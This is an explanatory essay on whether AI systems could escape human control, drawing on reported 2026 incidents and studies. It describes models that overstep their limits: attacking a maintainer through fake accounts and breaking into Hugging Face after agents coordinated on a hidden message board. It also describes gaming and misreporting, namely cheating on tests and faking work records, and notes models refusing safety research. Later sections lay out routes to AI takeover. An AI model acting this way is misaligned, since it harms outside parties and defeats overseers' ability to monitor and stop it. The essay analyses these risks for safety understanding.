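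Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for thinking that the maintainer was fictional. In 90% of its answers it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files. In 12% it treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was fake. The researchers identified 15 kinds of invalid justification, all of which favoured the conclusion that would let the model continue.

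Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". They think the motivation was probably to complete the task and suggest that training may have rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusions let them finish. They stress that their evidence for this is indirect, because they don't know how Anthropic trained the model.

The "DO NOT ATTACK" result supports their interpretation. Information about harm made no difference to the attacks, but a direct prohibition stopped 22 of 25. A system with a lasting goal of attacking the maintainer would have had little reason to obey. This is only moderately reassuring, because operators can't write every prohibition in advance, and this one failed 12% of the time.

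### Other actions on real systems

Some incidents look more like mistakes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during hacking tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the tests to the real internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* reports that in one case Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. The models thought they were attacking simulated targets, which they had permission to do, so the main failure was human. Even so, Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic found that Mythos 5, too, was biased towards concluding that its targets were simulated.

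Anthropic also searched its recent internal tests of unreleased models for attempts to escape the sandbox, the isolated environment where the tests run. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reported that no model had broken through the boundary in tests that used the company's own sandbox tools. Models had exploited various mistakes in how people set up the sandbox, but had not compromised any system outside it. Exploiting such mistakes looks like over-eager task completion and isn't by itself evidence of a goal that lasts beyond the task. The company also introduced a classifier that blocks escape attempts as they happen, ends the task and alerts a human.

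Users report a similar pattern. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. An AI classifier labelled 43.4% of the complaints as over-eagerness and 17.2% as destructive actions, and rated 3.4% as severe. Nobody has verified the complaints, and people don't post about agents that behave well, so the collection can't be used to estimate how often agents misbehave.

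### Whether this is rebellion

Ken Archer, a philosopher who works on responsible AI at Microsoft, and Nobel Suhendra, a student at Oxford, think that people are misreading these incidents. In *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (2026), they discuss the blackmail tests and the break-in at Hugging Face, and argue that the idea of rogue AI is contradictory:

1. A rogue AI is supposed to pursue an instruction single-mindedly, however ruinous the result.
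2. It is also supposed to be generally intelligent, which means coping with situations that nobody anticipated.
3. Coping with such situations requires the ability to notice that a plan has become absurd and to question it.
4. A system with that ability would not pursue an absurd instruction to the end, and a system without it is not generally intelligent.

Archer and Suhendra argue that language models are "plot extenders", which continue whatever story their instructions and earlier output have begun. They say that a language model, unlike a person, can't step back from a plan and consider whether it still makes sense. They therefore attribute apparent rebellion to the model's limited intelligence. They still think that AI poses risks, but they don't count rebellion among them.

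This fits the replays surprisingly well. Mythos 5 could answer correctly when asked about the maintainer, but it carried on with the attack when nobody asked. Other models' behaviour is harder to explain this way. When Opus 5 didn't go through with an attack in the institute's tests, it mostly reasoned that attacking would be harmful or outside the task, which looks a lot like questioning a plan. Archer and Suhendra could reply that the model was continuing a different story, but then it is hard to see what behaviour would count against their explanation.

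The argument also matters less for safety than its title suggests. A person can reflect carefully on a terrible plan and still carry it out, so being able to question a plan doesn't guarantee good behaviour. A system that was excellent at hacking but couldn't notice that its plan had become absurd would be dangerous whether or not it counted as generally intelligent. The argument is a good reason not to read hatred or ambition into the incidents, but it doesn't show that an AI must have either before people can lose control of it.

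### How often models cheat

The incidents show what can happen, but tests with many repeated runs are better for comparing models. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published such a comparison from its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios, and each model repeats every variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

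| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

These were tests, so the cheating harmed nobody. Gray Swan classifies the results as loss of control, but they measure shortcuts on assigned tasks and can't show whether a model has a lasting goal. The very large differences between models suggest that cheating depends heavily on how developers train them, and that a model can be capable without cheating often. Even an agent that cheated on only 0.8% of tasks, though, would cheat 8,000 times in a million tasks.

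Telling models not to cheat reduces cheating but doesn't eliminate it. The security company Dreadnode gave 22 models a set of hacking challenges. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports that the strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure, reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Four models cheated more under at least some of the instructions. Cheating also shifted away from searching the web for answers and towards probing the test's infrastructure, as one would expect if the models were still looking for any route to the answer.

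Experiments in which cheating spreads to new situations are evidence of something more lasting. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no earlier work. IBTimes UK's *Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward* reports that a model Anthropic had trained on real coding tasks began to hide its intentions and sabotage safety tools, though nobody had trained it to do so. Anthropic's researchers linked this to cheating that the model had learned during training.

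So over-eager task completion could be a source of worse behaviour as well as an alternative explanation for it. But tests for that behaviour in models closer to release have not always found it. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* describes tests of whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab. The tests found no confirmed cases, although two Claude models frequently refused to help with such research. None of the incidents or tests shows a model that aims to disempower humanity, and even that aim would fall short of RAND's first requirement.

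### Whether newer models are safer

After the July incident, Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs. The rate was lower for Claude models released later, at 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5. Among OpenAI's models, it rose from zero for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. That last figure is hard to interpret because in 89% of GPT-6 Astra's runs, its reasoning included the claim that the results it was seeing were fabricated.

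The optimistic reading is that attacking outsiders is a training fault that Anthropic found and largely fixed within months. The low cheating rates of the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models on Gray Swan's tests support this reading. On this view, LeCun was right that designers can add safeguards, and the incidents are the kind of early failure engineers learn from.

The pessimistic explanation for the improvement is that the models have become better at recognising tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this or better training is responsible. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently credit training, because the newer Claude models suspected much more often that somebody was testing their alignment.

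They also worry about why models held back. When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 didn't complete an attack, they mostly cited practical obstacles in their reasoning, such as being unable to create an account. GPT-5.5 may therefore have scored zero more because of limited ability than restraint, and a more capable model would face fewer obstacles.

The optimists better explain the differences in Gray Swan's results, since models of similar ability cheat at very different rates. But the fall in attacks by Claude models is weak evidence by itself, because both readings predict it. Records of ordinary use would be more informative, since models have less reason to suspect a test there. If training caused the improvement, unsanctioned actions in ordinary use should become rarer even as agents take on longer tasks and gain access to more systems.

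## Escaping notice, correction and shutdown

Even a very capable AI with hostile aims would achieve little if people noticed in time and switched it off. To prevent this, it would have to either escape their notice or keep running after they noticed, but it wouldn't need to do both.

### The off switch

Winfield's chain ends with people failing to pull the plug, which sounds like an odd thing to fail at. Samir Rawashdeh, an associate professor at the University of Michigan–Dearborn, joked in 2023 that people seem to forget that "we can always unplug them if they start misbehaving". He was one of three AI researchers there who thought that warnings of extinction were overblown, according to UM-Dearborn's *Is AI really a threat to human civilization?* (2023). Spelled out, the argument is roughly this:

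1. An AI system runs on physical machines that need electricity.
2. People know which machines those are, and control them.
3. If the system became dangerous, people would notice while they still had that control.
4. They would then be willing to switch it off.

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers make a broader version of this argument in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. They say that any path to extinction by a rogue AI passes through "natural checkpoints", large and visible changes at which people could intervene. One is the automation of the whole economy, from mines to chip factories, which would take many major steps. Another is governments building autonomous weapons of mass destruction. A third is the growth of AI's own infrastructure, since "data centers do not build themselves". In case an AI tries to talk people into building these things for it, the researchers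 propose teaching people to recognise manipulation and developing software against it, as we already do for phishing.

This is a stronger argument than the joke about unplugging, because people would have years and several chances to intervene, rather than having to find the right switch in an emergency.

Existential-risk researchers have three main replies. The system may spread to computers its operators don't control, which would make the second premise false. People may depend on it too much to switch it off, which would make the fourth false. Or it may behave well until it has become hard to stop, which would make the third false. Until 2026 this dispute was mostly about hypothetical systems.

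### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws, using a benchmark called ExploitGym. It had reduced the models' safeguards for the test. Each agent had its own sandbox with no direct internet access, and OpenAI intended the agents to work separately. Instead they found ways to talk to one another, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives most of the dates:

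| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves a note for other agents in a shared internal system |
| Late May | Agents reach the internet, and an internal team sees some of this activity |
| 4 July | Heavy use by the agents makes the shared system crash |
| 5 to 8 July | Security staff rebuild it, which also wipes the agents' messages, and testing resumes |
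| 8 July | Agents create a new message board and get back onto the internet |
| 10 to 12 July | Agents find Hugging Face passwords and break into its servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing who is behind it |
| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI leads staff to start stopping the test runs |
| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible |

An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release was mainly responsible for the intrusion. Its agents were trying to pass a test of 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board, 93% were among those 198. Most of the agents had already obtained the answers by cheating. They had concluded from reading about the benchmark online that the scoring would reject answers obtained that way, so they looked for a way around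 the scoring. OpenAI's version didn't make that check, and the intrusion didn't improve their scores.

METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 joined the attack. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on the investigation, had expected that a few agents had got out and perhaps left each other notes. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) quotes her finding of more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week.

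The harm was limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, and says the company found no tampering with its public models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) adds that its agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, that some agents copied private test data into a public dataset, and that the agents used exposed passwords to get into four accounts on other services. None of this affected OpenAI's customer data.

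The incident ended as Rawashdeh would have predicted. Hugging Face detected the intruders, removed their foothold and rebuilt the affected machines. OpenAI stopped the test runs, deactivated the main model, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access to it. Neither company has reported that the agents did anything that made the model hard to switch off.

Switching it off was easier than noticing the problem. Nearly eight weeks passed between the first signs in late May and the alert on 19 July. The people who dealt with the crash in early July didn't know about the message board, so they erased it by accident and then let the tests start again. OpenAI had monitoring software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it wasn't running on these tests. The company estimates that the version of the software it had by late August would have alerted its security team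 more than a day before the break-in.

### Spreading to other machines

An AI model is a set of files, so switching off one computer does not affect copies on another. A large number of copies would be hard to eliminate. If there were 100 copies and responders had a 99% chance of finding each one, independently of the others, they would have only a 37% chance of finding them all.

Copying its own files isn't very hard for a model that can reach them. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that a model from Meta had created a separate running copy of itself in 50% of trials, and one from Alibaba had done so in 90%. But nobody was defending the files in that experiment, and copying doesn't help a model avoid shutdown if its owner can find and delete the copy.

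The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested more of the process in 2025 with RepliBench, a set of evaluations that split self-copying into parts such as obtaining the model's files, getting computing power and staying in place afterwards. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of 20 groups of tasks when it had ten attempts at each. Models could rent cloud computers but struggled to pass identity checks and set up copies that would last. The institute concluded that the models of the time posed no credible threat of replicating themselves. The result is now fairly old, and hacking is one of the abilities that have improved most since.

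In early 2026, METR studied whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. It had access to the best internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A rogue deployment doesn't require a model to copy itself anywhere, since the agents could use the company's own computers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concludes that agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, but couldn't have made them robust against serious attempts to find and remove them. METR expected this robustness to increase substantially within months. Companies could leave the study without anyone knowing, so its results might have looked worse if participation had been compulsory.

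The July incident fits METR's description well. Hundreds of agents pursued their own project on OpenAI's computers for more than a week without permission, but they didn't last once people looked for them. OpenAI mentions no attempt by the agents to copy the model out of the company. They gained control of machines elsewhere but used them only to run commands. The model was still running at OpenAI, so stopping it there left nothing directing the other machines.

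The agents also didn't always work together. Some read the message board, decided that the project was unethical and left. Others got in each other's way or ignored requests to pause, and a few took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data. Copies of the same model don't necessarily act as a group, which makes a coordinated escape harder. But 700 agents still joined in, and OpenAI found that they were too ready to adopt goals from each other. One agent had doubts about running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system, but forgot them when another agent posted "GO".

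The reply is sound in principle, but the evidence so far supports only a weak version of it. Agents can spread their activity to other people's machines, but nobody has shown a leading model setting itself up somewhere its developer can't reach and staying there.

### Depending on it too much to switch it off

Rawashdeh answered his own joke by worrying that society could quickly come to depend on AI in a huge range of sectors, and that people would then say, "you can't just turn it off because it would crash the economy". UM-Dearborn compares this to the banks that governments bailed out because they were too big to fail.

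An AI system could avoid shutdown without hiding, copying itself or resisting. People might still be able to switch it off but choose not to, perhaps for good reasons. For example, switching off a system that runs hospitals might kill more people than leaving it on.

The Hugging Face case doesn't show whether a company would turn off a product that other people's work depends on, because nobody had built anything important on the internal research model involved. OpenAI's response does show that a company will accept some disruption to its own work. It paused part of its training for models it planned to release, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. OpenAI says this caused significant delays, but delaying research is a much smaller step than turning off a product people rely on.

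The intrusion also exposed a dependence on AI that Rawashdeh didn't mention. Hugging Face used AI to detect the attack and then to analyze a log of over 17,000 events, which took hours instead of days. For the analysis, it first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they didn't distinguish investigators from attackers. The company had to use a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines. If defenders need AI to catch AI, they can't switch off all AI during an attack, and they should have a model that they have other reasons to trust.

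The strength of this reply depends on what people would be giving up. A hospital that depends on one model is in trouble if that model misbehaves, but a hospital that can change to an older model or another company's can switch the bad one off with little disruption. Keeping such alternatives ready is ordinary engineering. It wouldn't help if every available model had the same fault, which could happen if developers trained them in similar ways.

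### Behaving well until stopping is hard

This reply worries existential-risk researchers most, and it also asks the most of the AI. It needs all of the following:

1. The system has a goal that people would object to.
2. It understands that they would retrain it or shut it down if they found out.
3. It can tell when they are testing it or could still stop it.
4. It can keep up good behaviour for the whole of that time without slipping.
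5. An opportunity eventually comes when stopping it would be hard.

Researchers now have quite a lot of evidence about whether models can recognise a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

That number is alarming, but its significance depends on how often the model also suspects a test during ordinary work. If it did so 90% of the time, its suspicions would be almost no help in telling tests from ordinary work, and a system that always thinks somebody is watching has a reason to behave all the time. If it did so only 5% of the time, it could tell the two apart very well. A model that considers whether it is being tested also doesn't necessarily change its behaviour as a result.

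Even a model that changed its behaviour when it suspected a test would risk exposure in the other 4% of tests. Suppose it misbehaves only when it doesn't suspect a test, and then only 1% of the time. In 1,000 tests, there would be about 40 it didn't suspect, and testers would have about a one in three chance of catching it at least once. They would have to run several thousand tests to be fairly sure of catching it. A more careful system would misbehave only when it had positive evidence that a situation was real, so it would behave well in those 40 tests too.

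The figure therefore doesn't show that the model is hiding anything. It does make good test results less reassuring.

The evidence from incidents on real systems is mixed. Rein (2026) writes in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that current AI systems still seem relatively bad at concealing misconduct. In the recent incidents, they left a lot of evidence in their written reasoning and in logs. Greenblatt reports that the agents in July only rarely seemed to want to deceive humans. They did try to tamper with records of their work, which led to false output in the record in more than 7% of the transcripts. But those fakes were experiments that were easy to notice, and the agents were mainly trying to fool the automatic scoring.

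A system that wrote its goals on a message board for 1,200 others to read was probably not patiently hiding them. But researchers can only study misconduct that somebody has found, so they may have missed systems that hid their goals more successfully.

Catching such behavior may also get harder. AISI measures how "monitorable" models are, meaning how likely monitors are to catch them when they do something undesirable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) finds that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected in May. Rein recommends that companies treat the software that records and displays an agent's activity as critical to security, because an agent that could alter the record could hide everything else it did.

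### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are safe in this respect because they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone undetected, and safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from milder misalignment. Anthropic thought it only "somewhat likely" that safeguards would hold if a model had undetected misalignment throughout its behaviour. It also listed ways it might be wrong, including that models might recognise tests more often than it believed.

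In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed more with the report's conclusion than with its reasons. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause it, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. The review was fairly light, since METR based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but removed nothing.

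This matters a lot for the off-switch argument. If Jurkovic and colleagues are right, people were safe in July mostly because the models couldn't have got away with much, and only secondarily because people would have caught and stopped them. That kind of safety won't last as models improve unless monitoring and alignment improve at least as fast.

### Whether people stop at checkpoints

Richards and colleagues expected people to see the danger coming and act. The events of 2026 are a small test of this, and people did not do well.

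People have sometimes failed to notice misbehavior by AI models. Of the four break-ins by Claude models during hacking tests, Anthropic found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It then discovered that the search had missed some transcripts, and in August it found the fourth break-in, which dated from January. That break-in had gone unnoticed for seven months because there was so much to read, not because the model had hidden it. A later search of 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

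Noticing a problem didn't always lead to a fix either. *The New York Times* reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the intrusion, worried that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so the models could come out on time, according to the passage reproduced in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026). The employees said the company added no security measures.

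Even a prompt response can be slow compared with how fast an AI works. In one case Rein mentions, OpenAI's monitoring flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person started reviewing it three minutes later, but the run went on for another two and a half hours.

A message board inside one company's test system is very different from the checkpoints that Richards and colleagues had in mind. Nobody could build a fully automated economy without others noticing. OpenAI also paused training after the intrusion, and it now expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity within 30 minutes unless they can show that the alert is false. The day before it took responsibility for the break-in, OpenAI had also described pausing a different model that left its sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*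 (2026).

People do act at checkpoints, but in this case they acted only after the harm. Acting afterwards is enough if the first serious failure is survivable. The natural checkpoints are most useful against an AI that needs factories and robots. They offer less protection if people want the automation anyway and see each step towards it as progress.

### A preview, or an accident that people contained

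Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, calls the incidents "a real-world preview of what it looks like to lose control of AI" in *AI Is at a Turning Point* (2026). Booth reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026) that observers saw the intrusion as the first real instance of a loss-of-control scenario, and points out that similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse.

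In *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, Gardels quotes Stuart Russell on a transition "where we no longer have a say in what happens". Russell says there is an earlier point, much harder to see, when the time left until people lose control becomes shorter than the time needed to work out how to keep it. Most of the people he talks to think this point has already passed. The headline goes further than Russell's quoted remarks, in which he doesn't say that people have already lost control. He thinks people might coexist with AI systems indefinitely if they learn to design safety in from the beginning. But he doubts that companies will stop on their own, because each fears losing to the others. One chief executive told him that governments wouldn't step in until there was a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, and regarded that as the best case.

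On a calmer reading, a security test went wrong and two companies dealt with it. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that Hugging Face had caught and contained the attack before it knew where it came from. Techdirt calls the word "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism. The models were also running without most of the protections that customers' versions have. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround its public product, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than 100-fold in some cases.

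By the strict definition in the *International AI Safety Report*, this wasn't loss of control, because people regained control within days of realising they had lost it. Bengio's word "preview" is still fair, because for more than a week nobody at OpenAI knew what the agents were doing, so nobody there could correct it. Verma (2026) similarly argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that companies moved quickly to lock down their systems after the summer's incidents, but their ability to detect a loss of control hasn't kept up with what AI can do.

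The lack of safeguards in the July incident is only limited reassurance, because developers run their newest and most capable models internally first, often with protections reduced so that they can measure what the models can do. If a model ever escapes permanently, it could well happen at that stage. The July incident was also not isolated. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, left a test environment or faked results, though any one of these may prove minor.

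### Brief escape and lasting independence

The agents in July escaped from their sandboxes but never became independent of OpenAI. The difference comes down to a few things that they would have needed and didn't have:

| What lasting independence would take | The agents in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| A copy of the model on machines its developer doesn't control | Kept running on OpenAI's machines |
| Enough computing power, and a way to keep paying for it | Used OpenAI's, at OpenAI's expense |
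| The ability to survive a determined clean-up | Stopped when people stopped the runs |
| A reason to carry on after the task | Mostly wanted to pass a test |

Computing power may be the hardest obstacle to overcome. The largest models need many specialised chips, so a stolen copy couldn't run on a laptop. It would have to rent or take over part of a data centre, where owners tend to notice unpaid bills and missing capacity. A smaller model could escape notice more easily, but would be less capable of keeping itself running. An AI that solved this problem would still need people to run the power plants and make the chips.

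The last row is the least certain. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and started collecting passwords and access because these might be useful to the group, which is a modest form of power-seeking. As far as anyone can tell, they still did it to pass the test.

The table leaves out one kind of persistence, in which behaviour recurs without any agent having to survive. The clean-up in early July closed off the access that agents had gained, but within days agents were back on the internet with a new message board. OpenAI had started the same model on the same kind of task, and the model's training had rewarded some of the behaviour that led to this. Stopping the runs ended the incident, but OpenAI had to stop using the model to prevent another.

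## Gaining the physical means to overpower people

The agents that broke into Hugging Face controlled some of its servers, but nothing that could physically hurt anyone. To overpower people, an AI would have to use its ability with software to gain physical power. It could take control of networked machines such as drones or water pumps, earn or steal money to buy what it needed, or get people to act for it, whether or not they knew that they were working for an AI.

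### Disaster, defeat and extinction

How much physical power an AI would need depends on the outcome. Causing a disaster takes the least. An AI that cut off a city's water for a week could kill many people and still be easy to shut down afterwards. Defeating organised resistance is much harder, because governments and armies would try to stop the AI and it would have to hold what it had seized. To kill everyone, it would also have to reach people on remote islands and in polar research stations, most of whom would pose no threat to it.

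Conquerors rarely kill as many people as RAND's team had in mind for an AI takeover. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* gives the example of Rotterdam, where German bombing killed 1,150 people in May 1940. The Netherlands then surrendered, although the dead were only about 0.01% of its nine million inhabitants. The Existential Risk Observatory concludes that an AI could also take control with far fewer deaths.

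That is true, but the example leaves out the German army, which had already invaded and was ready to occupy the country. Bombing alone has been much less successful at forcing countries to surrender. The Blitz killed more than 40,000 British civilians, but Britain kept fighting. If an AI could kill people but not occupy territory, the survivors might keep resisting.

Disease has helped conquerors on a much larger scale. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) cites an estimate that epidemics brought by European colonists killed 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas. Here too, the colonists took the land themselves. The survivors lost control of most of two continents, so a defeat can last for centuries without anything close to extinction.

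### What RAND concluded about each threat

RAND's team studied three threats an AI might use to kill everyone, and was most confident that nuclear war would not work. Vermeer writes in Scientific American that even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, some people would most likely survive. People are too spread out to target directly, the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there aren't enough warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland. According to The Sociable, the full report found "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction".

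This is not much comfort. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite one estimate that a war between the United States and Russia could kill over five billion people, though another research team expects less soot and a milder outcome. RAND's team also considered three ways in which AI might bring about the use of nuclear weapons:

- A government deliberately gives AI a part in the decision.
- AI deceives the people who decide, with propaganda or with false technical data.
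- AI gains unauthorised control of nuclear systems.

The Existential Risk Observatory points out that the RAND report treats deception and unauthorised control as serious risks and calls them non-existential only because it expects people to survive a nuclear winter.

The team was less sure about pathogens. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. Vermeer's article nevertheless calls a pandemic a plausible extinction threat, because deliberately designed pathogens could probably come close to 100% lethality. In the full report, which is more cautious, the team couldn't determine whether extinction was likely in this scenario but couldn't rule it out. The main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to find and kill them after most of the people who kept its machines running had died.

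Estimates of the risk from pathogens vary widely outside RAND. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite one assessment that the chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen is "extremely low", while Toby Ord's figure for the coming century is 1 in 30. Ord's figure covers any existential catastrophe from engineered pathogens, including those short of extinction, which explains some of the difference but probably not most of it.

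The team came closest to refuting its hypothesis that AI could not conclusively threaten extinction when it looked at climate. Ordinary global warming would not be enough, since people could move as far as the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and Vermeer writes that releasing a quantity weighing less than the plastic people make each year could leave nowhere habitable. The full report calls this "a true extinction threat".

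It also says it is unclear how AI would help bring this about. A human government could try to make and release the gases too, so the finding is better evidence of danger from the gases than from AI.

The Existential Risk Observatory objects that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to these three methods. This is a fair criticism of any claim to have covered every method, though a reader replied that the Observatory should have offered a concrete alternative. RAND's team acknowledges that an attacker might combine methods, and that a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next disaster. Its conclusion that a single method would fail is therefore better supported than any conclusion about several used together.

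Vermeer recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most dangerous gases and improving pandemic surveillance. These precautions would work equally well against human attackers, and they don't depend on predicting an AI's goals.

### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that AI could defeat all of humanity without being any cleverer than people. By "defeat" he means that AI systems could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He sets aside the question of why they would want to. He assumes that each can do whatever a skilled person could do remotely from a computer, and that they work together against humanity. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

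1. There would be a huge number of them, because running a model takes far less computing power than training it.
2. They could earn money by doing skilled work or trading, and use it to rent more computers and run more copies.
3. They could recruit human helpers through deception, threats, payment or sincere promises of good treatment later.
4. With money and helpers, they could set up a base where nobody would shut them down.
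5. From there they could build enough military equipment, or take over enough of other people's, to win.

The number of copies comes from a forecast by Ajeya Cotra. Karnofsky supposes that training the first such system, in about 2036, takes $10^{30}$ calculations, and that running one copy takes $10^{14}$ calculations per second. The computing power used for training could then run copies for a total of

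$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14}} = 10^{16} \text{ seconds} \approx 300 \text{ million years}$$

That is enough for 300 million copies to work for a year. They would outnumber the US armed forces, including reserves, by more than 100 to one and equal about 6% of the world's working-age population.

These inputs are very uncertain, but the argument can tolerate large errors. If each copy took 100 times as much computing power to run, there would still be three million of them, more than the whole US military. A more serious problem is that none of them would have a body. They could design a tank, but they would need factories, robots or people to build it.

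The copies might not work together either. The agents in the July 2026 intrusion didn't always cooperate, but 700 of them still joined it, so counting on the copies to disagree would be unwise.

An AI could plausibly earn money, since companies already pay for work done by AI agents. But the money would be useful only while banks and courts treated it as somebody's legitimate property. A government that discovered an AI controlled an account could freeze the account and seize whatever the money had bought, so wealth would help the AI most while it was still hidden.

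Recruiting helpers also looks feasible. People knowingly work for drug cartels, and someone who rents out a warehouse may not know what the tenant is doing there. The Existential Risk Observatory suggests that an AI could rob a bank or a cryptocurrency exchange and use the money to hire people. It might also use the media to change people's beliefs so that they didn't resist, although the Observatory admits that this is speculative. Evidence from real incidents is limited and mixed. When Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer, the maintainer refused. Each additional helper also increases the risk that someone will go to the police.

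The safe base is the hardest part to believe. Karnofsky suggests that it could legally belong to a human ally, be hidden among a company's servers or have a government's protection. He thinks that once it had enough destructive power, people would hesitate to attack it, as they do with many small countries. But small countries usually have armies and allies already. A new AI base would start with neither, and a data centre is large, fragile and dependent on electricity. The base would have to stay secret, or at least seem harmless, until it could defend itself.

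Government protection is more worrying because it would solve several of these problems at once. A state that expected the AI to give it an advantage over its rivals might supply the land, power and soldiers.

Karnofsky thinks companies and governments will create most of the copies of AI systems because they are profitable, and will let them operate vehicles, factories and weapons. If they do, his argument is much stronger, because the AI systems would need to turn existing equipment against its owners but wouldn't first have to raise an army in secret.

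### Whether people would fight back in time

The obvious objection is that people would resist. Almost everybody would lose from an AI takeover, so governments that agree on little else would have good reason to cooperate against it. Karnofsky replies that civil wars and revolutions also come with warning signs, yet people can start fighting very quickly once they see a chance of winning. The comparison is imperfect, because a revolution usually has the support of a large part of the population.

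RAND's *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) examines how a government might respond, using four two-hour exercises in which participants played senior US national security officials. Seventeen of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, and most of the rest were analysts. Vermeer, who led the extinction study, co-wrote the report.

The exercise begins with a cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, which kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the participants learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack, have spread around the world and are taking over factories.

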